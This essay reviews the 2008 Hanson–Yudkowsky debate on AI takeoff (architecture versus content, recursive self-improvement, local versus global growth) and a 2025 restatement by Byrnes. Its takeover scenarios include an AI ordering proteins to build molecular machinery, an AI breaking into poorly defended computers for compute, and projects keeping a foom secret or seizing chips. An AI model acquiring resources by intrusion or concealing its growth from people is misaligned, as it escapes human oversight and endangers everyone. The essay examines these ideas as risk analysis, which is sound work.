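# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff: architecture versus content

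## The 2008 exchange and the terms it used

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, about how machines as intelligent as people would arrive and what would happen next. Yudkowsky thought that a small group might find a few deep ideas about how thinking works and use them to build an AI, which might then improve itself until it outclassed the rest of the world. Hanson thought that AI would get better much as economies do, through a great many small improvements that many firms make, sell and copy. The exchange is usually called the AI-foom debate, after "foom", Yudkowsky's word for the sudden rise he had in mind.

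### How the debate ran

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but on this subject he relied mostly on the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In June 2008 he wrote that "some of us" wanted to design an intelligence that could redesign itself down to the machine code. He wanted it to be "Friendly", meaning that its goals would stay good for people however much it changed itself.

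The two had already discussed the matter at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson suggested that they check whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted the growth rates economists had observed. Yudkowsky later admitted that it had never occurred to him to try. In June 2008 they traded preliminary posts. Hanson wrote about innovation and past jumps in the economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with what he called a down payment on his views, and Hanson replied the same day.

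The main series opened on 12 November, when Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help improve its other tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to reveal itself only when it can undercut most industries at once. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. For the next month the two men posted almost daily. Two guests joined on 22 November to respond to Hanson's picture of an economy run on computer copies of human brains. Carl Shulman argued that the first project with a cheap working copy could put millions of copies of its own best engineers to work on the next version, and so pull far ahead of its rivals. James Miller, an economist, expected the American and Chinese militaries to race each other to build such copies and to take great risks to win. Hanson began to wrap up on 7 December, and by the next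 day Yudkowsky had written that he too felt burned by the conversation. When Yudkowsky published the last post of the series on 15 December, neither man had persuaded the other.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a free ebook published by MIRI, reprints the posts with some of Hanson and Yudkowsky's own comments. The book needs to be read with some care as a record of 2008. The statistician Haggstrom (2013) noted in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* that the chapters depart from chronological order in places to follow the argument. The post "AI Go Foom" is dated 10 November, which must be a misprint because it quotes a post of 18 November.

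A bigger source of confusion is that later claims appear beside the early ones. Hanson's comparison of minds to cities, which improve through thousands of local adjustments and not through a grand theory of the city, appears among the posts of 1 December 2008, although he wrote it in February 2010. The phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" comes from a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, where Yudkowsky said he had borrowed it. (The ebook dates the event to 29 June and the community site LessWrong to "Wednesday June 30"; that Wednesday was the 29th.) The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. The audience favored it by 45 to 40 beforehand and rejected it by 33 to 32 afterward, with many more people undecided. Hanson's tidiest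 account of the disagreement, with numbered reasons on each side, dates from July 2011, and his version in which an AI might take over the world in "a weekend" dates from February 2013. In 2008 Yudkowsky spoke of hours or weeks, and said that his argument would still hold at a much slower pace.

### Architecture and content

Hanson did not define "architecture" and "content", the two terms that frame the debate, until 7 December, near its end. He wrote that a system's architecture is its "most important, least modular features" and that its content is its small modular features. A feature is modular if an engineer can add or replace it without disturbing the rest of the system. In a program that answers questions, for example, the method of drawing inferences is part of the architecture, and the stored fact that Paris is the capital of France is part of the content.

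In a comment on 6 December, Hanson said that by "content" he meant anything within an architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well. Facts are the simplest sort of content, but skills and habits count too. On this account, a human baby is born with a good deal of content, because its genes equip it to expect certain patterns in what it sees and hears.

A weakness of this definition is that if architecture means the most important features, nobody can deny that architecture is important. The useful half of the definition is modularity, which lets one ask how much of a system's ability comes from parts that others could copy piece by piece, and how much from a basic design that they would have to adopt whole.

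The two men also classified some things differently. On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and he counted knowing to look for causes in one's surroundings as part of it. His main example was the Bayes net, a diagram of how one thing makes another more or less probable, which a program can use to reason from evidence. Hanson would have called at least some of this content, since it guides what a mind attends to. But they also disagreed about where such knowledge comes from and how much of it an AI needs, so agreeing on labels would not have settled the debate. Yudkowsky expected programmers to supply a small, very general core and the AI to learn the rest. Hanson granted that a clean core was worth having but thought it would not take anyone far, because an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

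The contrast between architecture and content is older than the debate. Hanson traced it to Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and to a 1993 remark by two of its leaders, R. V. Guha and Douglas Lenat. They wrote that researchers could get only so far by fiddling with "empty AIR", their abbreviation for architecture, implementation and representation. Content was the bottleneck, they said, and somebody would eventually have to supply it. Lenat had concluded from building an earlier self-modifying program that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson quoted the remark on 1 December and argued that if people overrate architecture, a sudden takeover by an AI with a superior architecture becomes less plausible.

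Yudkowsky used two related terms, "insight" and "cognitive content." An insight is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems much easier to solve. His example was calculus, which made a great many physics problems easy. A deep insight into thinking would likewise make many problems in designing minds easy. Cognitive content is what an AI has already learned, as opposed to the raw data it learned from. For example, a chess program's cognitive content is what it has worked out about chess from a database of games.

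### Foom, takeoff and emulation

Yudkowsky's central claim, stated on 1 December, was that "a fast, local increase in capability" was likely at some point in the development of AI. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He used "foom" to mean that the AI would become far smarter than anything else around, able to produce in a short time technology that would take people decades. His example was an AI that designs proteins, orders them over the Internet from a laboratory that delivers in 72 hours, and uses them to start building molecular-scale machinery.

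Both men sometimes used "foom" broadly. Hanson titled a post about rapid growth across a whole economy "Emulations Go Foom", and Yudkowsky wrote of a "collective FOOM". Their debate was about the narrow kind, which is both fast and confined to one place.

A second pair of terms therefore distinguishes local from global takeoffs. In a local takeoff, one AI or project grows rapidly and pulls far ahead of everyone else. For example, a single laboratory's program might go in a month from obscurity to doing better research than all other laboratories combined. In a global takeoff, the growth is just as real, but many AIs, firms and trading partners share it. For example, thousands of companies might sell one another better and better AI components, so that output soars while no company gets far ahead.

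Yudkowsky proposed that recursive self-improvement would drive a local takeoff. He defined it as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, the procedures by which it thinks. For example, a programmer might ask an AI for a better method of storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming job, except that the AI uses such a method itself. If it finds a better one, it can install it and start the next job with a better memory. Writing a chess program doesn't improve the AI in this way. Yudkowsky credited the general idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had named the resulting feedback an intelligence explosion.

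Machine intelligence could also come from emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. Engineers would make one by scanning a brain and simulating its parts. A firm might scan one gifted engineer and run a thousand copies of her for less than a thousand engineers would earn. Hanson first called these copies "bots", but readers objected, so he suggested "ems", which became the usual name. He thought emulations would probably come before AI designed from scratch, and guessed that they would take two to six decades. Yudkowsky grouped them with modified humans and did not count them as AI.

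### What both men accepted

On 18 November Hanson listed the points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree. Machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk. It would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest the next few decades. It might come through emulation or through direct programming, which would take a few big insights and many small ones. Historical trends were only a weak guide to the future. Some people should already be working on how to make such machines friendly.

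Hanson thought the next great change in the economy would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month. At the time, it was doubling about every sixteen years, by the figure Yudkowsky used, so Hanson was forecasting growth roughly 200 to 800 times faster.

Hanson saw the largest gap between his view and Yudkowsky's in how likely they thought it was that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. As rough figures, he gave this less than 1% and took Yudkowsky to give it more than 10%. Hanson attributed the difference to method. He trusted vetted abstractions, concepts that a community of specialists has already tested on many familiar cases, such as diminishing returns in economics. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own making. Yudkowsky replied that a self-improving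 AI would be new enough to break the old generalizations, so one had to reason from causes. To Haggstrom, the contrast looked like one between induction and deduction, with Hanson extending past trends and Yudkowsky combining mechanisms to derive something nobody had seen yet. Haggstrom found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book, but declined to say who was right.

### Speed and locality

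Yudkowsky observed that most critics of the foom scenario objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson mostly agreed. In his post of 7 December, he criticized Yudkowsky's growth mathematics and then wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He asked readers to imagine many AI developers with real customers, who mostly keep to common standards and share content, and whose products improve mainly as that content accumulates. Such an industry might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project in it would leave all the others behind.

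Hanson also disputed the speed. On 10 December he guessed that an AI would need about sixty doublings in capability to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world, and said that hardly any AI researcher or growth economist would expect so much growth in a week. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect it either. He said it might take some years to push the AI to a critical point, and that the steep part would begin only after that. The next day he wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.

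Much of the disagreement over speed disappears when those numbers are compared with Hanson's own forecast. An economy that doubles every week completes sixty doublings in about fourteen months, and one that doubles every month takes five years. Yudkowsky's two years falls between them. The two men could have agreed on the pace of change and still disagreed about whether it would happen inside one machine or across the world.

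Speed and locality affect each other. A slower rise gives rivals more time to copy the leader, buy from it or attack it, which makes it harder for the lead to stay local. Hanson pointed out that if a foom took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

Both men cared whether a takeoff would be local because that affected who would have control. If one AI outgrows everything else, its goals determine what happens to everyone, so getting those goals right beforehand is nearly all that matters. Hanson thought that in a global takeoff people could rely on the institutions that already keep the peace among strangers, such as property rights, insurance and trade. Yudkowsky thought a global takeoff would still be unsafe, because biological brains could not adopt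 the improvements that AIs would be selling one another, and humanity might fall behind all of them.

Hanson suspected that the dispute over locality depended on how powerful architecture is in AI, how many architectural insights anyone could find, and how quickly. If ability depends mostly on content, a newcomer with a clever design still has to gather the content everyone else has, and trading is the quickest way to do that. A project with a powerful enough design would not need to trade.

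## Yudkowsky's claims: a few deep insights and one project pulling ahead

Yudkowsky never set out his whole argument in one place in 2008. He came closest on 11 December, in a post called "What I Think, If Not Why", which lists his positions and deliberately leaves out the reasons. Most of the reasons are in posts from the previous three weeks. The argument has five steps, given here with page numbers from the ebook of Hanson and Yudkowsky:

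1. Intelligence is the ability to learn things, and it comes mostly from architecture (11 December, p. 406).
2. Architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights, such as the one behind Bayes nets (11 December, pp. 406–407).
3. Human programmers improve an AI by ordinary means until it can do AI theory, that is, research on how to build minds (1 December, p. 249; 2 December, p. 268).
4. The AI then rewrites its own methods of thinking, so that each gain helps to produce the next. Neither evolution nor human history had a loop like this (1 December, pp. 236–250).
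5. The gains stay inside that AI, because minds with different designs cannot easily exchange what they have learned or the code they run on (3 December, pp. 278–281).

### Why a few insights might be enough

When Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is about learning and not about knowing, he was criticizing Cyc, the project to enter common-sense facts by hand. He thought AI researchers typed in facts because people find it easy to recite facts and very hard to describe how they learn. He argued on 1 December that a program full of such sentences, without the machinery to put them to use, is like a tape recorder playing back human speech, and that adding more sentences at great expense doesn't help (p. 241).

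He also expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person does. A few programmers could teach it at first, and later it could learn from the mass of material already in electronic form (pp. 402–403). His argument needs this claim, because an AI that had to buy most of its content from other firms could hardly pull ahead of them.

Yudkowsky's example of a deep insight was the Bayes net. Suppose someone finds the lawn wet and suspects rain, then notices that the sprinkler is running. Rain now seems less likely, though nothing about the weather has changed. A programmer can reproduce that reasoning with a diagram that links both rain and the sprinkler to the wet lawn and gives the probability of each combination. The program then uses the rules of probability to calculate how likely rain is. The same rules work for diseases and symptoms, or for faults in an engine, so programmers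 don't have to write new ones for each subject.

Yudkowsky illustrated the alternative with a parable (24 November, p. 142). Creatures evolve the ability to add five to things, then the ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until their special cases cover nearly everything they meet, but they never acquire addition itself. In his view, evolution mostly works like this, while a designer who understands addition can do without the special cases.

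Yudkowsky gave very little support for the claim that architecture consists mostly of such insights. On 11 December he admitted that he had hardly addressed it on the blog, and he invited readers to consider how much more lawful intelligence seemed to them than when they had started reading. On 8 December he had described wearing himself out on a walk by asking how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" (p. 359). Hanson read the paragraphs that followed as his answer and objected that they were irrelevant to the question. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't offered them as an answer (p. 399).

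Yudkowsky later put a number on this at the Jane Street debate in June 2011, guessing that researchers still needed about ten insights as large as the one in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's book on Bayes nets (p. 445). He based the guess on what an encyclopedia of the cognitive sciences did and didn't explain, and conceded that this was one of his more intuitive arguments. He was sure that the number was neither one nor a thousand, and thought it probably wasn't a hundred. The "one or two" insights he mentioned later in the debate (p. 450) were the advantage an AI would need over its competitors, not what people still had to learn before they could build it.

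### How an AI could come to improve itself

Yudkowsky called a newly built AI a "baby" and said it would get stuck almost at once if it had to improve itself (p. 249). Its programmers would therefore have to improve it, at the usual speed of human software development, and he allowed some years for this. On 2 December he expected the big change to come when the AI could do AI theory, and he suggested as a test that it should be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook (p. 268). By 11 December he regarded that as the latest point at which a foom could start, and thought it would probably start considerably earlier (p. 403).

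Yudkowsky thought the deep insights could come from the AI rather than its programmers. In his default case, a team with shallow insights builds an AI that makes haphazard changes to itself until it understands intelligence better than they do (pp. 273, 403). He also considered this the nightmare case, since nobody would have secured the AI's goals along the way. His position is harder to refute than the phrase "a few deep insights" suggests, because it allows for the first powerful AIs to be messy and for their makers to be unable to explain how they work.

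To explain why self-improvement would differ from earlier kinds of progress, Yudkowsky divided the work behind any solved problem into five levels. The design of a bridge is one example of such a problem.

| Level | For a human engineer | For a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: what designs the mind | Natural selection | Its programmers at first, then the AI |
| Cognitive: the machinery that thinks | Brain circuits, which nobody can yet rewrite | Algorithms, which it can rewrite |
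| Metaknowledge: how to find things out | Science and mathematics | Science and mathematics |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | How gravity works, and how its own code works |
| Object level: the job at hand | The bridge | The bridge, or a better memory for itself |

An improvement at any level helps with everything below it. A better brain does better science, which produces more knowledge and so better bridges. Improvements at lower levels have done very little to improve the higher ones. Building bridges, for example, has not changed engineers' brains. In June 2008 Yudkowsky had described the optimizing levels as "protected" (pp. 59–61), because natural selection and later the human brain worked in the background while their products accumulated. He allowed a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed how natural selection worked, and writing and science, which changed how people used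 their brains. He thought each of these had sped history up, although each altered the protected levels only slightly.

When an AI designs itself a better memory, it solves an object-level problem like the bridge, but the solution becomes part of its own cognitive level. The AI is doing for itself what natural selection did for people, so the top and bottom rows of the table merge.

Hanson doubted that this was so special. He wrote on 25 November that many innovations widen the range of things people can improve, and asked why the word "recursive" should be reserved for changes to mental architecture (p. 159). Yudkowsky answered that inventing science is not the same as rewriting neural circuitry. He argued that people overlook the circuitry because they cannot observe it in themselves, so they credit their knowledge instead (p. 241). He said one has to look at a chimpanzee to see how much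 difference the circuitry makes. The distinction seems sound, but it matters as much as he thought only if most of a mind's ability lies in the cognitive level, which is his claim about architecture again.

An AI that can rewrite itself may still improve only a little. Yudkowsky's example was an optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster. A programmer can also run it on its own code. Suppose this makes the compiler 20% faster, and the time saved lets it find 20% more improvements. Each pass then adds a fifth of what the previous pass added, so the total gain goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never passes 25% (p. 154). If each pass added more than the one before, there would be no such limit.

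He compared the difference to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depended on how many further atoms each splitting atom caused to split. If the average is 0.9994, the reaction dies away. The fifty-seventh layer took Fermi's reactor past the threshold of 1. At 1.0006, its intensity doubled every two minutes (pp. 138–140). By analogy, Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve very rapidly. A steady rise at a pace comfortable for humans would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely (p. 249).

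Yudkowsky himself pointed out a weakness in the analogy. Neutrons are all alike, but a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code over and over (p. 140). An AI might therefore be above the threshold for a month, fall below it when the easy improvements run out, and pass it again after the next good idea. Its progress would then come in bursts, with pauses in which others could catch up.

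### Other routes to a sudden jump

Besides self-improvement, Yudkowsky relied on cascades, in which one development makes a different one easier, and that one makes a third easier. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. Farming also produced surpluses that could feed specialists, who spent their whole lives thinking about one subject (pp. 136–137). A cascade can make history appear to jump even when the effort behind it stays the same.

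An insight can produce a jump by itself because it lets someone skip a long search. Yudkowsky thought programmers with insights into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over those without them (p. 143). One insight may also lead to another, but repeating Newton's work would not produce a calculus twice as powerful.

Yudkowsky described a resource overhang as a large stock of something useful that an AI could get all at once (p. 238). In his example, an AI on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take fifty years (p. 261). It then breaks into badly defended computers on the Internet, or finds work that pays well enough to rent as many as it likes. Yudkowsky guessed that, for an AI of middling design, ten thousand times as much computing power might speed up improvement only tenfold (p. 263). That would cut the fifty years to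 five, which isn't a foom. But each further improvement would now run on ten thousand times as much hardware and would be more likely to lead to another, much as adding uranium to a pile makes each neutron more likely to split an atom.

The quality of the design still matters. Yudkowsky wrote that a vast increase in computing power does very little for a stupid algorithm, and that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon (p. 262).

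Processor speed was another overhang. By Yudkowsky's figures, a 2008 processor ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fired at most a hundred or so times a second. The first program to think well might therefore also think very fast (p. 266). He stressed that his reasons for expecting a jump did not all have to be true (p. 288).

### How fast

Yudkowsky expected a foom to take "weeks or hours" (p. 235), but his argument required only that it take no longer than the two years he later allowed (p. 403).

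He arrived at the shorter figure partly by counting processor operations. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week, about 10¹⁷ in two years and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He called the range from a week to a century a narrow window, which suggests that a foom would have no particular reason to fall inside it and could easily be faster. But the count only gives the amount of computing that fits into a week. It doesn't show how much a foom would need, or how long the AI would have to wait for experiments, deliveries and anything else that doesn't run at processor speed.

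### Why the gains would stay in one AI

In a comment in late November, Hanson told Yudkowsky that he was still waiting for him to argue the key point, which was why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to the others (p. 129). Yudkowsky answered on 3 December, basing his argument on the AI of the time. Someone writing a chess program in 2008 could get a database of games, but could not buy what another program had worked out from those games and plug it in, because the two programs would have different architectures (p. 278).

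Even two copies of the same AI would have trouble sharing what they learn. If each sees an apple for the first time, forms its own concept of it, and builds further thoughts on that concept, the copies in effect think in different languages (p. 278). They could begin to match their concepts by looking at the same apple, but they would need a special language to trade knowledge directly. As computing gets cheaper, it also becomes easier to pass around the raw data and let every AI do its own learning (p. 280).

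Improvements to code face the same barrier. An AI can change its own memory system much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI whose memory works differently. General ideas are easier to transfer, and Yudkowsky granted that a major insight might be well worth selling. But the buyer would have to understand the idea and work out how to build it into itself, so it would already have to be capable of AI theory. By his account, a foom should have started before many such AIs existed (p. 281), so trade in ideas would begin too late to matter.

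Yudkowsky allowed an exception for AIs of a single design whose makers meant them to trade what they learn, and he doubted that translation would hold back superintelligences for long (p. 279). The exception is a large one, since a successful developer could sell thousands of copies of one AI. Yudkowsky admitted that things might change, but said it was up to his critics to show that they would (p. 280).

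### Accepting speed without locality

Yudkowsky's case for speed depends on the AI rewriting its own methods, with cascades, insights and overhangs as further reasons. His case for locality depends mainly on the barriers to trade. It also requires an AI that can learn most things without buying content, and it is stronger if one group has insights that the others lack.

One can accept the argument that takeoff would be fast and still reject the argument that it would be local. If all AI companies used the same basic design and one company's AI found a better way to store memories, the others could buy it and install it the next morning. Each gain would still help produce the next, but the takeoff would be global.

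The case for locality is also easier to undermine than the case for a jump in ability. Several things could each produce a jump, but easy sharing would remove most of the reason to expect one winner. A slower rise gives rivals more time to copy the leader, so Yudkowsky was relying much more on secrecy and the barriers to trade when he said that a two-year foom would be enough.

In 2011 Yudkowsky separated the question of whether a machine could produce content millions of times faster than people do from the question of whether one basement would get such a machine before all the others (pp. 451–452). He thought a lone winner was much more plausible if the speedup was possible. Hanson objected that plenty of other people would have fast computers in their basements too.

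### A restatement from 2025

Most AI safety researchers now expect a more gradual takeoff, but the older view still has defenders. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argued that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. He does not think that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have this core or will ever grow into superintelligence. His evidence for the core is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into a rather small genome, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with this one design, unmodified.

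Much of this is close to Yudkowsky's position in 2008. Byrnes also thinks intelligence is the ability to work things out, not the knowledge one already has, and he too mentions Pearl, whose simple framework cleared up decades of confusion about cause and effect. But his numbers are more extreme. He guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. He estimates that getting from a seemingly irrelevant AI to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research, spread over two years at most. He reads the forecast *AI 2027* as putting the same research at millions of person-years.

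Byrnes argues that such a core could exist even though nobody has found it, because a simple answer can still take a long time to find. He suggests that the Riemann hypothesis may be an example. Nobody had proved it when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He also doubts that language models will discover the core themselves, because he expects them to remain research aids comparable to search engines.

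Another objection is that weak and expensive versions of the new AI would come first, and the world would see them improve. Byrnes answers that something would have to hold them back for years between "impressive" and "superhuman", and he cannot think what it would be. He compares them to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it well beyond that took little more. That he can't think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that there isn't one. The basic idea of a language model is also simple enough to explain in a few pages, yet people needed years to turn it into something useful. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he maintained that language models needed a long series of improvements because they depend on huge amounts of data and computing power, which a brain-like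 AI would not.

He disagrees with Yudkowsky about recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could happen but isn't necessary for a fast takeoff. He argues that by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to redesign itself, it is already that good at everything else, so the disputed part of the takeoff is already over. Self-improvement would only shorten a rise that was going to be short anyway, because he expects the simple core alone to make it fast.

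Byrnes also gives a different reason for the locality claim. He says little about whether AIs can exchange what they learn. He expects one project to pull ahead because the AI's rise would be over before its developers had put anything on sale or the rest of the world had noticed. This fits awkwardly with two of his other expectations, that researchers will publish much of the early work openly and that tens of thousands of people and groups could train such an AI once the method was known. A lead of a few months would have to be decisive. He thinks it could be, because the first AI to seize some extra chips would be better placed to seize more.

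## Hanson's claims: accumulated content and growth across a whole economy

Hanson mostly attacked the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, the claim that an AI's gains would stay inside it. He thought an AI would need far more knowledge and skill than any one project could produce, so projects would do better by sharing than by working alone. His argument has four steps (the page numbers refer to the ebook of Hanson and Yudkowsky):

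1. Most useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them (15 November, p. 10).
2. Minds are like this too, so AI won't happen "without a whole lot of content" (6 December, p. 341).
3. New technologies begin in great variety and then converge on standards, which make sharing easier (6 December, pp. 339–341).
4. When AI projects share standards and content, the whole sector may grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project could zoom far ahead (7 December, p. 355).

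Hanson could support his claims about tools and standards with examples from the history of technology. Growth economics doesn't bear on his claim that minds are like tools in this respect. For that claim, he relied on the lesson Lenat drew before starting Cyc and on his own impression of AI research.

### UberTool and its thousands of small insights

Hanson began with tools because people have always used tools to make better tools. A lathe can make parts for a better drill, which can help make a better lathe. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, the whole set may improve quickly. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He added that such storms usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy (pp. 3–4).

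UberTool, the imaginary company in Hanson's opening post, plans to spend millions on a set of tools that help improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements private until it can undercut most industries. The potential gains are so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing, but an investor would still need some reason to believe that UberTool has that chance.

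Replacing the tools with an AI's methods of thinking turns the UberTool scenario into Yudkowsky's. Hanson asked why anyone who found the scenario unreasonable for UberTool should find it reasonable for an AI (p. 11). The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which introduced the computer mouse but never came close to taking over anything. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped the team much, because they would still have lacked the thousands of small insights that make such tools productive.

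The comparison flabbergasted Yudkowsky (p. 44). A mouse doesn't change the brain of the engineer who uses it, and he thought changing the brain was the whole point. UberTool is therefore a good test of whether tools that improve tools are enough for a takeover, but it can't show what happens when the toolmaker improves too.

### Minds full of content

On 6 December Hanson wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture (p. 341). He argued that nobody could build a working cell, an ecosystem or a developed economy that way, because each needs a lot of good content as well as a good structure. He had seen AI researchers endlessly vary a few old architectural ideas in systems "starved for content" (p. 355). He blamed this partly on academic incentives, which reward writing papers more than collecting content.

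Hanson gave a broader version of this argument on 9 December (pp. 385–386). People have inherited innovations from the evolution of cells and minds, and from the habits of hunters, farmers and industrial workers. He thought most of this inheritance was modular content that had built up steadily, with occasional changes of architecture. He expected machines to inherit much of it. An emulation of a person's brain would start with everything that person knew, and developers might later move the contents of emulated minds into new architectures.

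Hanson contrasted this with an AI that "reinvents everything from scratch" from its architecture and raw data (p. 387). Yudkowsky objected that this didn't represent his views "even poorly" (p. 388). He too expected an AI to learn from what people had written. Human writing is hard to classify as either content or data, because a library is content to a person who can read but raw data to a machine that can't yet. If an AI learned most of what it knew from human writing, Hanson could say it had inherited human content, and Yudkowsky could say a good architecture had learned from data.

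### What decides how far a leader gets ahead

On 16 November Hanson asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone, and listed fifteen factors that affect how much better the best firm does than the others (pp. 12–14). Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added more. The table shows the factors that matter most for AI.

| Factor | Effect on the leader's advantage |
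|---|---|
| Lumpy design: quality depends on a few crucial choices | Larger |
| Unequal resources | Larger |
| Cumulative advantage: winning once helps a firm win again | Larger |
| Cheap grabbing: a firm can seize and hold something valuable at little cost | Larger |
| Legal barriers to sharing | Larger |
| Interdependence: firms buy inputs from one another | Smaller |
| Information leaks | Smaller |
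| Shared standards | Smaller, because firms can use what leaks |
| Structure variance (added by Yudkowsky): competitors have very different designs | Larger |
| Recursivity (added by Yudkowsky): a competitor's output quickly improves the competitor | Larger |

A made-up example shows how three of these factors work together. Suppose lawnmowers are scored from 0 to 100, and the score depends on a single design choice, which a firm gets right half the time. With such a lumpy design, some firms will score 100 and others 0. Now suppose the score depends on a hundred separate choices, each with the same odds and worth one point. Nearly every firm will score between 40 and 60, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and the best of ten firms will typically score about 58.

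Information then leaks when an average firm, with 50 points, buys the leader's mower, takes it apart and tests the pieces. It will find about 29 good choices that it had missed. If it copies those and keeps its own good ones, it will score about 79 and overtake the leader. The leader can catch up by copying in return, but it will stay at 58 if it neither copies nor trades.

Shared standards make this copying possible. If the leader's blade doesn't fit the other firm's mower, the firm can't combine the best pieces of each design and has to copy the whole mower, faults included, and settle for 58. Hanson expected AI to resemble the mower with a hundred choices and interchangeable parts, while Yudkowsky expected a few choices to matter enormously and parts not to fit other designs.

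The example leaves out recursivity, which might let a leader improve faster than others could copy it. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term and saw no reason AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of human toolmakers (p. 17).

Hanson put more weight on how easily innovations leak to others. He thought humans left chimpanzees behind because useful genes can't easily cross between species, whereas people can imitate one another's inventions. So he pressed Yudkowsky to say what would stop AIs from imitating one another too (p. 128).

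### Standards and dependence on others

Yudkowsky answered that AIs had incompatible designs. He had looked over the architectures proposed at conferences on general AI and could hardly imagine any two of them trading what they had learned. Hanson replied on 6 December that new technologies usually look like this at first (p. 339). Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Designs vary most while they are only imagined. Once people build them, they learn what works, customers converge on the popular versions, and firms that stick with odd standards tend to become marginal.

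He also thought conferences were the wrong place to look. Visionaries like to start from scratch, but companies that sell software try much harder to make their products compatible. A loner would rarely beat an established group whose members could build on one another's improvements (p. 341).

This is a good reply to an argument based on the state of AI in 2008, but convergence doesn't always help the followers. Hanson's own list of factors includes network effects, where users may prefer the product others use even if it isn't the best. An industry could therefore settle on a standard that one company controls, while Hanson's conclusion requires a standard that competitors can use.

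Hanson had another reason to doubt that one project could advance on its own. On 27 November he posted parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky" (pp. 189–192), in which he argued that futurists expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency, for example when they imagine space colonies that make everything they need. He thought the idea of a local takeoff rested on the same mistake, because it requires a field in which a small group can make enough progress to take over the world without advances from elsewhere. He granted that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but argued that groups that trade with everyone else also improve and remain far ahead.

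Yudkowsky pointed out that people don't always divide up work when they could. For example, sending information costs almost nothing, yet an ordinary computer does most hard calculations on its own chips instead of sending them to distant specialized ones (p. 194). He acknowledged that this proved nothing. Hanson agreed that future conditions might favor either more or less local production, and doubted that anyone knew which.

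### The comparison with cities

Hanson explained his comparison of minds to cities in the post of 9 February 2010 (pp. 231–233). He cited an estimate that the land in and around New York City, without its buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. People pay this much mainly to be near the other people there. Nobody deeply understands how the city works so well, and much of its layout dates from the time of horses and typewriters.

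He then imagined that some very clever people discover a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a far better city, sell the land for trillions, use the money to improve the theory, and finally build a war machine and enslave everyone. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because nobody believes in such a theory. A city works well when people have got many interdependent details right. Hanson thought the same of minds, and that both cities and minds "best improve gradually" because nobody knows enough to redesign either all at once.

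The comparison illustrates Hanson's view more than it supports it, since it would persuade only someone who already thought that a mind was as much of a patchwork as a city. A programmer can also make a thousand copies of a program, change one thing in each and keep the best, which nobody can do with New York. Even if minds are masses of detail, developers might therefore be able to improve the details very quickly.

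### Fast growth without a lone winner

Hanson expected rapid change. In a 22 November post, he described how a race to build emulations might go (pp. 88–92). Nobody would raise a trillion dollars for an attempt with a 1% chance of success. Once such an attempt cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. Eventually one group would produce a sane and cooperative emulation, though perhaps one too expensive to sell.

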